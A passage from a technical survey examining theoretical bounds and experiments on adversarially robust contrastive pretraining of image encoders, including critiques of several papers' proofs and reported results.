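| A9a | 48,842 | 123, 62, 31 | One layer |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 57, 29, 14 | One layer |
| Waveform | 5,000 | 21, 11, 6 | One layer |
| MNIST | 70,000 | 56 × 56, 28 × 28, 14 × 14 | Five layers |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 64 × 64 × 3, 32 × 32 × 3, 16 × 16 × 3 | Five layers |

The one-layer encoders are linear, and the five-layer ones use ReLU activations. Wen and colleagues trained each encoder against ℓ∞ PGD attacks and measured the AUC of a downstream classifier under attack. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random example of the target class a higher score than a random example from outside that class, so random guessing gives 0.5. The gap is the absolute difference between the AUC on attacked training data and the AUC on attacked test data, averaged over ten runs.

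The gap was smaller at lower dimensions, and also when Wen and colleagues added a penalty of 0.05 or 0.15 times the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer. Both results agree with the theory, but they don't test the dependence on the logarithm of k, because none of the reported experiments varies the number of negatives.

A smaller gap also doesn't imply better robustness. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 on both training and test data, so its gap is zero. Heavy projection or a strong penalty could shrink the gap by making the classifier worse on both, and the gaps alone can't rule this out. The theorems concern the gap in contrastive loss, not in downstream AUC. The attack radii also go up to 0.4. On pixel values from 0 to 1, that is 102/255, nearly 13 times the usual radius for CIFAR-10.

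### When more negatives tighten the bound

A logarithm of k is better than a factor of k, but it still doesn't explain why more negatives would help. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, obtained a bound for clean training that improves with k by changing the loss they want to estimate. Lei and colleagues compare the training loss with its expected value for the same k. Li and colleagues compare it with the loss that would result from using every possible negative:

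L(f) = E[ t · log E⁻ exp( ( f(x)·f(x⁻) − f(x)·f(x⁺) ) / t ) ]

Here E⁻ averages over all negatives x⁻. Training replaces this average with one over k sampled negatives. Unlike InfoNCE, this loss leaves the positive out of the denominator, but the omission matters little when k is large.

The gap then has an outer part, from using only n anchors, and an inner part, from using only k negatives for each. If every anchor has its own independent negatives and these come from other classes, Theorem 4.5 bounds the gap by a quantity of order

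1/k + 1/√n

The inner part is small because the sampling errors of different anchors are independent and mostly cancel. What remains is a bias, since the logarithm of a sample average is on average slightly below the logarithm of the true average. To bound this bias, Li and colleagues rewrite the logarithm as a minimum:

t · log E⁻[exp(Δ/t)] = min over μ of { μ + t · E⁻[exp((Δ − μ)/t)] } − t

where Δ is the negative's similarity minus the positive's. The number μ now acts like a parameter fitted to the negatives, and replacing one of k negatives hardly changes the fit.

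If all anchors share one set of negatives drawn from the whole population, an unusual set affects every anchor similarly, so the errors don't cancel. Theorem 4.6 then gives a rate of 1/√k + 1/√n for k negatives and n anchors. Whether the negatives are shared or separate, adding more eventually stops helping because the anchor term dominates. With separate negatives and n = 50,000, the two terms are equal at k = √n ≈ 224, ignoring constants.

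However, the constants are too large to ignore. The inner part of Theorem 4.5 is 2t·e^(8B/t)/k, where B is the largest possible similarity. With cosine similarities, t = 0.5 and k = 1,022, this part is about 8,700, while the loss lies between −2 and 2.

*Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (Whiteley, 2026) proved a much smaller bound on the same kind of bias, (e^(2/t) − 1)²/(8k). For the same example, this bound is about 0.35, or 0.18 in the units of Li and colleagues, who multiply the loss by t. At t = 0.1, this bound is also extremely large, and a simple limit of 2/t = 20 is tighter.

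Whiteley uses this kind of estimate to interpret InfoNCE as training for similarity search, the task of finding the stored items most similar to a query. The encoder's search picks each of k unseen items with a probability proportional to the exponential of its similarity to the query, divided by t. An idealised search instead weights each item by how much likelier it is to come up as a positive for the query than as a random draw from the data. After subtracting log k, the expected InfoNCE loss differs from the cross-entropy between the two searches by at most

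(4/(t·k)) · E[ρ²] + log(1 + e^(2/t)/k)

where ρ is the idealised weight. This difference is of order 1/k. The rate describes only how well InfoNCE matches the search objective, and the gap between training and expected loss still contains a term of order 1/√n.

The first term depends heavily on how positives are chosen. If they are drawn independently from ten equally common, non-overlapping classes, E[ρ²] is 10. With t = 0.5 and k = 1,022, the whole difference is then at most 0.13. If each positive is instead a view of the anchor's own photograph, and the 50,000 photographs share no views, E[ρ²] is 50,000 and the first term alone is about 391.

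Whiteley also keeps the averaging over negatives when bounding the complexity term, so the bound on that term depends on k only through an average of the negatives' sizes, which stabilizes as k grows. Lei and colleagues' bounds use the largest size instead, which can keep growing with k if the inputs are unbounded. Pixel values are bounded, so this improvement matters less for images.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of k on CLIP, a method that learns to match images with captions. They trained models on 6, 10 and 14 million image–caption pairs, with shared sets of negatives ranging from 1% to 100% of the number of pairs. Every model processed 320 million samples in total. Accuracy on ImageNet and on two retrieval datasets rose with the number of negatives and then levelled off. That point grew with n, at a rate between √n and n but closer to n, which fits the predicted trade-off. The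 experiments measured downstream accuracy, so they don't show how large the generalization gap was.

### What an attack would change

Neither of the 2026 papers analyses attacks, and proving the 1/k rate under attack would probably require a new argument. In clean training, the sampling errors of different anchors can cancel because they are as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. An attacker who sees the sampled negatives can choose perturbations that make the errors raise the loss, so they no longer cancel.

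For example, suppose two perturbations do equal damage when averaged over all negatives. With k sampled negatives, the loss from each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1/√k. The attacker picks whichever perturbation does more damage on the sample. The resulting increase in the average loss is much larger than the clean bias:

| Negatives k | Clean bias | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
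| 100 | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0056 |

The attacker's gain shrinks only as 1/√k, where k is the number of negatives. A real attacker can choose from many more than two perturbations, so the gain could also grow with the input dimension d. In a standard worst-case argument, the gain would be of order √(d/k), which is about 1.7 for CIFAR-10 with 1,022 negatives. A proof that the gain is smaller would need to show that the encoder responds to perturbations in far fewer than d independent ways.

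More negatives should still reduce the slack in Zou and Liu's inequality that comes from letting the attacker see the images in each tuple. As k grows, the sampled negatives resemble the whole population more closely, so seeing them helps the attacker less. But each anchor still has only one positive, so the advantage from seeing the positive remains.

Whiteley's search interpretation may also not apply to methods such as RoCL, which use attacked views as positives. It requires that positives never fall in a region where the data distribution assigns zero probability, but PGD produces very specific pixel patterns that ordinary photographs and augmentations might never contain. If so, the weight ρ would be undefined, and the bound on the difference between the InfoNCE loss and the search objective would no longer apply.

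## Bounds from the distance between clean and attacked features

Tran and colleagues start from the loss on clean images and ask how much an attack can change the distribution of the encoder's features. They argue that if attacked images as a group have nearly the same features as clean ones, a classifier that does well on clean images should also do well under attack. They first posted the paper in 2023 and later revised and retitled it. This section uses the proofs from the appendix of an earlier version and the theorem numbers from the revised one. Zou and Liu had already proved their inequality when Tran and colleagues wrote that nobody had examined how contrastive loss relates to robust classification loss.

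### Comparing two distributions

An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. (The "f" is a conventional name and has nothing to do with the encoder.) Let P be the distribution of clean features, Q the distribution of attacked features, and r(z) = Q(z)/P(z) their ratio at the feature vector z. The divergence is

E[ v(r(z)) ], averaged over z drawn from P

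where v is a convex function that equals zero at r = 1. Tran and colleagues use two versions. With v(r) = (r − 1)², the result is the χ² divergence, which has no upper limit. With v(r) = |r − 1|, it is twice the total variation distance, written V here, which lies between 0 and 2.

Suppose clean features fall into three regions with probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and an attack changes these to 50%, 40% and 10%. V is then only 0.18, but χ² is 0.83. Almost all of the χ² divergence comes from the third region, where attacked features are ten times as common as clean ones.

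### From clean loss to attacked loss

Let S(W) be the average cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier W on clean images, that is, the average of −log of the probability it gives to the correct class. Let A(W) be the average of the square root of that loss when an attacker targets W, and let Q_W be the resulting distribution of features. Theorem 4.1 states that

min over W of A(W) ≤ min over W of √S(W) · ( 1 + √χ²(Q_W, P) )

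The proof writes the attacked average as a clean average with weights r, and then splits r into 1 and r − 1. The first part is the average root loss on clean images, which is at most √S(W). For the second part, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E[ |r − 1| · √ℓ ] ≤ √E[(r − 1)²] · √E[ℓ] = √χ² · √S(W)

where ℓ is the loss at a clean feature vector. The square root in A(W) makes the clean loss S(W) appear on the right. Without it, the same argument would produce the average squared loss. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once to r itself, without splitting it, gives the slightly better factor √(1 + χ²).

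A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least log 2, so the square root of that loss is at least 0.83. The robust error rate is therefore at most A(W)/0.83.

### Matching features, wrong labels

The theorem compares the overall distributions of features, without regard to class. This is a problem if an attack can swap the features of dogs and cats, because the overall distributions then match even though every label is wrong.

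For example, suppose dogs and cats are equally common and feature space has two regions. Clean dogs fall in the first region 99% of the time, and clean cats fall in the second 99% of the time. A classifier that gives 99% probability to each region's usual class has a clean loss of 0.056. Now suppose an attacker can place any image in either region, and puts every dog in the second and every cat in the first. Each region still contains half of all images, so χ² is zero and the theorem's bound is √0.056 ≈ 0.24, but the attacked root loss is 2.15. No other classifier meets the bound either, because the best one against this attacker gives both classes 50% probability and has a root loss of 0.83.

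The error is that the proof gives each attacked feature vector the labels of clean images with the same features. An attacked image of a dog therefore counts as a cat if its features match a cat's. This would be reasonable for images, because a small perturbation doesn't turn a dog into a cat, but for features it assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove.

The proof works if the divergence compares features and labels jointly, which amounts to computing χ² separately for each class and averaging the results. In the example, this divergence is 99 and the bound rises to 2.59, above the true value of 2.15.

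The same difficulty is well known in domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on labelled data from one setting has to work in another. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example. The source data are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the upper half. The target data are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the lower half. Shifting both to the interval from 0 to 1 makes their distributions identical but reverses the labels. Any classifier's error rates on the two datasets then add up to 1, so reducing the source error increases the target error. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on moving from simulated to real data, calls such swaps "cross label matching".

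To cover this case, the standard bound in domain adaptation includes a term that Theorem 4.1 lacks, the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both datasets. Zhao and colleagues point out that this term is 1 in their example.

### Features outside the clean range

The χ² divergence is infinite if attacked features have positive probability anywhere that clean features have none. The bound then gives no guarantee, even if the attacked features are far from the classifier's boundary on the correct side. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the related point that domain adaptation is impossible without overlap between the datasets or some other assumption.

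Even when the distributions overlap everywhere, χ² grows quickly with the number of features. If clean features follow a normal distribution with h independent coordinates, and an attack shifts each coordinate by s standard deviations, then

χ² = exp(h·s²) − 1

With 128 coordinates and s = 0.2, χ² is about 166, and the factor in Theorem 4.1 is about 14. With s = 0.5, χ² is about 8 × 10¹³.

### Adding the clean contrastive loss

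Theorem 4.2 replaces the classifier's clean loss with the clean contrastive loss. Like Zou and Liu, Tran and colleagues use the latent-class model and the mean classifier. The attack on the eventual classifier is unknown during pretraining, so they take the largest divergence that any perturbation rule a could cause within radius ε:

min over W of A(W) ≤ √( L(f) − log k + c ) · ( 1 + max over a of √χ²(Q_a, P) )

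L(f) is the clean InfoNCE loss with k negatives, and c stands for corrections that vanish as k grows. The bound subtracts log k because InfoNCE sums over the negatives, so the loss increases with k even if the features stay the same.

The appendix proof leaves out the class frequencies in one step. Restoring them for M equally common classes adds log M under the square root, or 2.30 for ten classes. This term is necessary, as an encoder that gives every image the same features shows. Its InfoNCE loss is log(k + 1) and no attack can change its features, so the bound without log M is close to zero. But a classifier on these features can only guess, and its loss is log 10. For an encoder that sends ten classes to ten evenly spaced points, the quantity under the root would be −1.62 at t = 0.5 without log M. Including log M raises it to 0.68, which equals the mean classifier's loss.

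Even in this ideal case with no attack, the root of 0.68 only guarantees an error rate below about 99%. This limit falls to 1.4% at t = 0.1, because a lower temperature lets the mean classifier give higher probabilities to the correct class.

The maximum over perturbation rules causes a more serious problem because it includes harmless rules. At radius 8/255, for instance, an attacker can round every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels, and photographs almost never consist only of those levels. If the encoder gives different images even slightly different features, the rounded and clean images share almost no feature vectors. V is then close to its maximum of 2 and χ² is very large, although rounding may barely move the features.

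An f-divergence behaves this way because it doesn't take into account how far apart two feature vectors are. A bound that uses distance avoids the problem. For features of length 1, the mean classifier's cross-entropy changes at most 2/t times as fast as the features, which gives

attacked loss ≤ clean loss + (2/t) · E[ max over x′ of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ]

This simple bound isn't in the paper. It also covers the swapped classes, since an attack has to move features a long way to swap them. It can still be loose, because a shift of 0.1 in every image's features adds 0.4 to the bound at t = 0.5. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* gives some empirical support for measuring each image's shift directly. It reports that making clean and attacked features more similar improves robustness, particularly near the end of the network.

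### The worst loss near the trained weights

Theorem 4.2 uses the expected contrastive loss, which can't be measured during training. Theorem 4.4 uses a PAC-Bayes bound to replace it with a loss on the n training tuples. This kind of bound applies to a network with random weights. The distribution of the weights after training may depend on the data, and the bound grows with the difference between that distribution and one fixed in advance.

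Tran and colleagues centre a normal distribution on the trained weights θ. Its spread is small enough that a random draw nearly always lies within a distance ρ of θ. The average training loss over these draws is then at most the largest training loss within that distance, apart from a small remainder. The result replaces L(f) with

max over ‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ρ of L̂(θ′) + B

where L̂ is the training loss. With P weights and σ = ρ/(√P + √(log n)), the main part of B is

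( P / (2√n) ) · log( 1 + ‖θ‖²/(P·σ²) )

The step from random weights back to θ also requires that adding noise to the weights doesn't reduce the expected loss. This is plausible near a minimum but isn't true everywhere.

The first term is low when θ lies in a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. This motivates using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing training technique. SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

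The bound is vacuous as a numerical guarantee. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and 50,000 tuples, B is about 17,000 even if the whole weight vector is no longer than ρ. The clean InfoNCE loss can't exceed about 11 with 1,022 negatives and t = 0.5. Part of the excess arises because the proof sets a scaling parameter in the PAC-Bayes inequality to √n. The best value would reduce B to about 67, which is still above the maximum loss.

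*Tight PAC-Bayesian Risk Certificates for Contrastive Learning* (2024) obtains tighter, non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for SimCLR, but only without attacks.

### Adding the attacked contrastive loss

Theorem 4.7 gives a second bound, this time with attacks in the contrastive loss. It uses the hybrid pairs described earlier, with a clean anchor and an attacked positive. If L_a(f) is the InfoNCE loss on these pairs under perturbation rule a, the appendix bound is

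min over W of A(W) ≤ √( max over a of [ L_a(f) + (e^(1/t) + 1/t)·V(Q_a, P) ] − log k + c )

Here the proof does compute the divergence separately for each class and averages the results. The swap also raises L_a(f), because attacked dogs no longer resemble clean dogs. V is always finite, but its coefficient rises from 9.4 at t = 0.5 to about 22,000 at t = 0.1. The main text of the earlier version gives a different formula, with no square root and a coefficient of 1 + e^(2/t), which is 55.6 at t = 0.5.

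The proof has two gaps besides the missing log M. It builds the classifier from the average attacked features of each class, but the attack depends on the classifier, and the proof doesn't show that a classifier and attack consistent with each other exist. It also treats the average features of clean negatives as if they were the average attacked features.

Using the clean class averages as weights fixes both problems. The similarity between an attacked image and its clean class average is then exactly what the hybrid pairs measure. Only the part of the loss that involves the other classes requires a divergence, and for features of length 1 that part always lies between −1/t and 1/t, apart from log M. The attacked cross-entropy is therefore at most

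L_a(f) − log k + log M + V(Q_a, P)/t + c

where a is the attack on this classifier. The coefficient falls from 9.4 to 2 at t = 0.5, and V no longer has to be computed class by class. This version isn't in the paper either. It suggests that the basic idea is sound, provided that the attacked contrastive loss accompanies the divergence.

Theorem 4.9 takes a weighted average of the bounds in Theorems 4.4 and 4.7, with any weight λ between 0 and 1. Both theorems bound the same quantity, so the average is also a valid bound, but it is never tighter than the smaller of the two. The theorem is meant to motivate a training method that combines the clean loss, the attacked loss, flat minima and a small divergence.

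### GSA-RSL

Tran and colleagues call the resulting method GSA-RSL. It adds a discriminator, a small classifier that tries to tell clean features from attacked ones. In the earlier version, the discriminator is a single layer applied to the 128 outputs of the projection head. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Create two augmented views of every image in the batch.
2. Attack the second view with seven steps of PGD at radius 8/255. The attack raises the InfoNCE loss between the two views and also moves the features towards values that the discriminator recognises as attacked.
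3. Train the discriminator on the clean and attacked features of the second view.
4. Update the encoder to lower the InfoNCE loss on the clean pair and on the pair with the attacked view, while making the discriminator's task harder. SAM applies only to the clean loss.

The discriminator estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds log 2. The theorems don't cover this replacement. Theorem 4.7 could be restated with the exact Jensen–Shannon divergence, since V² is at most eight times that divergence. However, χ² can be infinite even when the Jensen–Shannon divergence is small.

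However, a trained discriminator can only underestimate the divergence, and one with a single layer can detect only differences that a flat boundary separates. If an attack spread the features out equally in all directions, the estimate could stay near zero. An advantage of using a single layer is that the discriminator would be largely unaffected by harmless changes such as rounding. A theorem about this method would need a divergence defined by a limited set of classifiers. Domain adaptation already uses such a divergence, and Zhao and colleagues note that it becomes the total variation distance only when every classifier is allowed.

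### Results on CIFAR-10

With linear probing on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues report 76.35% clean accuracy and 34.23% accuracy under AutoAttack for RoCL, compared with 85.08% and 38.60% for GSA-RSL. The comparison depends on how they trained RoCL, because Luo and colleagues measured less than 30% for it under AutoAttack. GSA-RSL's 38.60% is close to what Luo and colleagues report for ACL and well below what they report for their own method.

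Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the clean contrastive loss. Adding only this loss gives 84.44%, so SAM and the discriminator together add the last 0.64 points. The earlier version of the paper has a more detailed ablation, using PGD with 20 steps and a linear classifier trained on clean images. The last column here is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, roughly the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly after the attack.

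| Weight of clean loss | Other components | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 70.54% | 38.97% | 55% |
| 0.5 | None | 77.54% | 40.72% | 53% |
| 1 | None | 81.14% | 41.08% | 51% |
| 2 | None | 84.80% | 41.78% | 49% |
| 2 | SAM | 85.09% | 41.97% | 49% |
| 2 | Discriminator | 84.12% | 41.93% | 50% |
| 2 | Both | 85.01% | 41.82% | 49% |

The clean loss adds 14.26 points of clean accuracy and 2.81 points of robust accuracy. SAM and the discriminator, the two components that come most directly from the new theorems, then add 0.21 and 0.04 points. They add 0.51 and 0.74 points when the linear classifier trains on attacked images. The tables give one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

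### Clean loss and the usual trade-off

Tran and colleagues call the effect of the clean loss surprising, because supervised adversarial training usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. They believe they are the first to report the effect of the clean loss's weight, though the best variant of ACL already added a clean contrastive loss to the attacked one in 2020.

The results don't really contradict the trade-off. Without the clean loss, the classifier gets 29% of images wrong before any attack, and those images can't count towards robust accuracy. The supervised network that Kim and colleagues trained against attacks got 18% wrong, so there was room to improve both accuracies at once. The share of correct predictions that survive an attack still falls, from 55% to 49%. On CIFAR-100, a weight of 2 raises clean accuracy from 26.23% to 43.36% and robust accuracy from 13.86% to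 17.06%, while the share falls from 53% to 39%. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the share is about 45% for both RoCL and GSA-RSL, but these methods differ in more than the clean loss.

Training the linear classifier on attacked images also brings back the trade-off. With a weight of 2 and no other components, it lowers clean accuracy from 84.80% to 81.35% and raises robust accuracy from 41.78% to 45.71%.

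Theorem 4.2 loosely fits this pattern. Its bound multiplies a term for the clean loss by a term for the damage an attack can do to the features, so lowering the clean loss helps only if the second term doesn't rise too much. Plain SimCLR, which trains on the clean loss alone, has almost no robustness, so somewhere between equal weights and no attacked loss, putting more weight on the clean loss must start to reduce robustness. In the ablation, robust accuracy was still rising at a weight of 2, the largest tested.

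## How adversarial pretraining changes the learned features

The divergences in the previous section compare whole distributions of clean and attacked features, so they don't show how far an attack moves any single image. Following one image at a time leads to a simpler argument. Suppose no allowed perturbation moves the feature vector f(x) by more than a distance δ. A linear classifier gives class c the score w_c·f(x). If y is the correct class and j is any other, the margin under attack is

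(w_y − w_j)·f(x′) = (w_y − w_j)·f(x) + (w_y − w_j)·( f(x′) − f(x) )

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at least −δ·‖w_y − w_j‖, so no attack can change the prediction if the clean margin exceeds δ·‖w_y − w_j‖ for every j.

For example, let the weight vectors be (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "cat", so that their difference has length 1.41. A dog with features (2, 1) has a margin of 1. If attacks can move its features by at most 0.5, the margin stays above 1 − 0.5 · 1.41 ≈ 0.29, and the classifier still labels it correctly. Another dog has features (1.2, 1), which attacks can move by only 0.2. These features are more stable, but the margin is only 0.2, so an attack that moves them to (1.06, 1.14) makes the classifier label the dog as a cat.

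Stability matters only relative to the margin, because dividing all features by ten makes both δ and every margin ten times smaller.

### How often frozen encoders meet the condition

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved this condition for any frozen encoder, however it was trained. They also bounded the loss. Let S be the average, over n images, of the largest distance an attack can move the features, and let w_max be the length of the classifier's longest weight vector. For the cross-entropy loss, with at least 95% probability,

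attacked loss − clean loss ≤ 2 · w_max · S + 1.36 · B/√n

where B is the largest possible loss and the n images played no part in training the classifier. The distance bound given earlier for the mean classifier is a special case, because that classifier's weight vectors are no longer than 1/t. Computing S requires no labels, so a user can estimate it before choosing a downstream task.

Nern and colleagues took two encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained on labeled images, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They trained linear classifiers on the encoders' features, using clean images from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and Intel Image (scenes such as forests and streets). They then attacked the resulting models with PGD, at radius 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder.

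| Pretraining data | Downstream data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% | 1.05 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% | 53.2 |
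| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% | 2.75 |

Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, as the theorem requires. But the condition explains only part of the robustness. In the first row, about two thirds of the robust images don't meet it, because an attack that moves the features a long way may not move them towards another class. The loss bound is loose for the same reason. In that row it allows an increase of 8.6, but the measured increase was 0.74. PGD can miss the largest movement, so an image that appears to meet the condition has no strict guarantee.

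S was 1.27 on ImageNet itself, so the large values for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST suggested that robustness would not carry over to them. Enlarging these small images to 256 × 256 pixels caused part of the problem. When Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images only to 128 × 128, robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, although S fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. S can indicate a serious mismatch, but it predicts accuracy only roughly.

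Updating the whole encoder on clean images also changes S. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, this raised S from 0.98 to 8.93 and cut robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%. For the ImageNet encoder on Fashion-MNIST, it lowered S from 53.2 to 9.0 and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 63.5%. Both changes fit the argument, but they show that little can be inferred about the fine-tuned network from the S of the frozen encoder.

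### From attacked contrastive loss to stable features

None of this explains why contrastive training under attack should make features stable. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, supply a link. Their theorem assumes that the downstream loss changes at most Λ times as fast as the features. It then states that

attacked loss − clean loss ≤ Λ · √( 2 − 2t·( log(k + 1) − L_a ) )

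where L_a is the expected InfoNCE loss with k negatives when the positive is an attacked copy of the anchor. Unlike the latent-class inequality, this bound needs no assumption about classes, but it includes the clean downstream loss, which contrastive training has to keep low in some other way.

The derivation has four steps:

1. By the definition of Λ, an attack raises the loss by at most Λ times the distance it moves the features.
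2. For features of length 1, the square of that distance is 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked views.
3. InfoNCE equals −s/t plus the logarithm of a sum of k + 1 exponentials. If this logarithm is at least log(k + 1) on average, then s averages at least t·(log(k + 1) − L_a).
4. Jensen's inequality turns this into a bound on the average distance.

Step 3 holds if the k + 1 similarities average at least zero. If the negatives are clean and independent, this condition is met whenever the positive's similarity isn't negative on average. Liu and colleagues also use attacked images as negatives, and the condition isn't guaranteed for those.

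The bound on the distance can be tight. If attacks don't move the features and all 1,022 negatives have similarity zero with the anchor, the square root is 0.08 at t = 0.5, close to the true distance of zero. At t = 0.1, it is 0.79. False negatives also loosen the bound. For an encoder that maps each of ten classes to its own point, with the points evenly spaced, and ignores every perturbation, the square root is about 0.62 at t = 0.5, although the true distance is again zero.

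The factor Λ is a bigger problem. In the application that Liu and colleagues have in mind, it covers everything between the features and the loss, including a large network trained without attacks. They derive Λ in their appendix by assuming that the encoder's features move by at least some fixed fraction of any change in the image. Λ is inversely proportional to this fraction. A more stable encoder has a smaller fraction and hence a larger Λ, so the bound as a whole need not improve. The derivation also leaves out the large network's sensitivity to its input, which is what an attacker would exploit.

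### Cleaning images before a frozen network

Liu and colleagues used the theorem to motivate CRoPD, a way to protect a large pretrained network without retraining it. CRoPD places a small autoencoder in front of the network to compress each image to a feature vector and then reconstruct the image from that vector. The autoencoder is trained to minimize the reconstruction error plus λ times the attacked contrastive loss on the feature vectors. In most of the experiments, the large network stays frozen, and a linear classifier on top of it is trained on clean images that have passed through the autoencoder.

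An autoencoder can have a small reconstruction error without protecting the network from attacks. One that returns its input unchanged reconstructs clean images perfectly and attacked images almost perfectly, but it passes every perturbation on to the network. Liu and colleagues prove that the classification loss on attacked images can then be very large.

The clearest test of the contrastive term used only the airplane and automobile classes of CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 19.14% without an autoencoder and 22.09% with one trained only to reconstruct images. Adding the contrastive term raised it to 34.65% with λ = 0.1, 77.42% with λ = 1 and 80.28% with λ = 10. ARAE, an existing autoencoder trained to reconstruct images correctly under attack, reached 36.22%. Clean accuracy fell from 99.54% without an autoencoder to 96.66% at λ = 10.

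The results on full datasets are harder to interpret:

| Dataset | Autoencoder | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.56% | 1.19% | 5.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ARAE | 87.96% | 7.73% | 13.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | CRoPD | 79.31% | 40.31% | 66.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 81.11% | 4.39% | 9.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | ARAE | 76.02% | 47.86% | 23.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | CRoPD | 80.14% | 56.59% | 18.25% |

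AutoAttack should be stronger than PGD, but on CIFAR-10 CRoPD's accuracy is 26 points higher under AutoAttack. AutoAttack probably failed to work properly against this combination of networks. CRoPD's true robust accuracy is at most the 40.31% measured with 20-step PGD, and may be lower, since going from 10 to 20 steps had already reduced accuracy from 47.99%. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack lowers accuracy more than PGD does, and CRoPD's 18.25% is no better than the 18.48% of the autoencoder trained only to reconstruct images.

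On CIFAR-100, training CRoPD's autoencoder and classifier took about 8 hours, compared with 19.6 hours for adversarial fine-tuning of the large network. The protection transferred well from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, but poorly in the other direction. When Liu and colleagues used an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 to protect a CIFAR-100 classifier, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 55.16%, almost as high as with an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-100. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, robust accuracy was only 10.84% with an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 40.31% with one trained on CIFAR-10. The two tests also differed in the large network, which had been fine-tuned on clean images for CIFAR-100 but not for CIFAR-10.

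### Feature purification

The stability argument treats the encoder as a black box. A different line of work looks inside the network for what makes features unstable. It began with supervised learning, when Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, analysed a network with one hidden layer. They assumed a sparse-coding model, in which each input is a combination of a few building blocks out of a large dictionary:

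x = M·z + noise

The columns of M are the building blocks, and they are mutually orthogonal. The d entries of the vector z give the amount of each building block, and most of them are zero. The label depends on a weighted sum of these entries.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training leaves each hidden unit with a "dense mixture", a small weight on a great many building blocks. Suppose a unit that should respond to the first of 10,000 building blocks has a weight of 1 on that block and 0.01 on each of the others. A clean image contains ten building blocks, each of size 0.32, so the unwanted weights add at most about 0.03 to the unit's input. An attacker can change all 9,999 other blocks by 0.003 each. This perturbation has a total length of only 0.3, but it adds 0.3 to the unit's input, about as much as the first building block does when it is present.

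The dense mixtures don't reduce accuracy on clean images, so training on more clean data doesn't remove them. In the model, a network trained on unlimited clean data still has almost no robust accuracy. Adversarial training removes the mixtures, and the network then resists any perturbation within the radius. Allen-Zhu and Li call this feature purification because adversarial training keeps most of each learned feature and cleans up a small part. They observed a similar pattern in a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to over 42% while the weights of most units stayed highly correlated with their earlier values.

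### Purification without labels

In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to contrastive learning. They use nearly the same data model but study the networks with the lowest loss under attack rather than the training process. Each hidden unit has a gate that blocks weak noise by passing on its input v unchanged if |v| reaches a threshold and outputting zero otherwise. A purified unit responds to only one building block.

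A small example shows why this helps. Suppose an image contains only the first of four building blocks, at size 1. One network has a unit for each building block, with a threshold of 0.25. Another has a single unit that adds up all four. Both output 1 for the clean image. An attacker with a perturbation of length 0.2 can change the first network's output by only 0.2, because the perturbation is too small to open the gates of the other three units. In the second network, the first building block has already opened the gate, so the attacker can add 0.1 of each building block, which also has length 0.2, and change the output by 0.4.

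In general, the damage from a small attack is proportional to the length of a vector of exposed weights. This vector covers only the building blocks present in the image when units are purified, but can cover the whole dictionary when they are heavily mixed. If an image contains 10 of 1,000 equally weighted building blocks, the length is √10 ≈ 3.2 with purified units and up to √1,000 ≈ 31.6 with heavily mixed ones.

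For contrastive learning, Xing and colleagues replace InfoNCE with a simpler loss on pairs. Half the pairs are two noisy views of the same z, and half come from independent draws. The network is trained to distinguish the two kinds, while the attacker perturbs one member of each pair. Xing and colleagues tie the output layer to the hidden weights by a fixed formula to keep the problem tractable.

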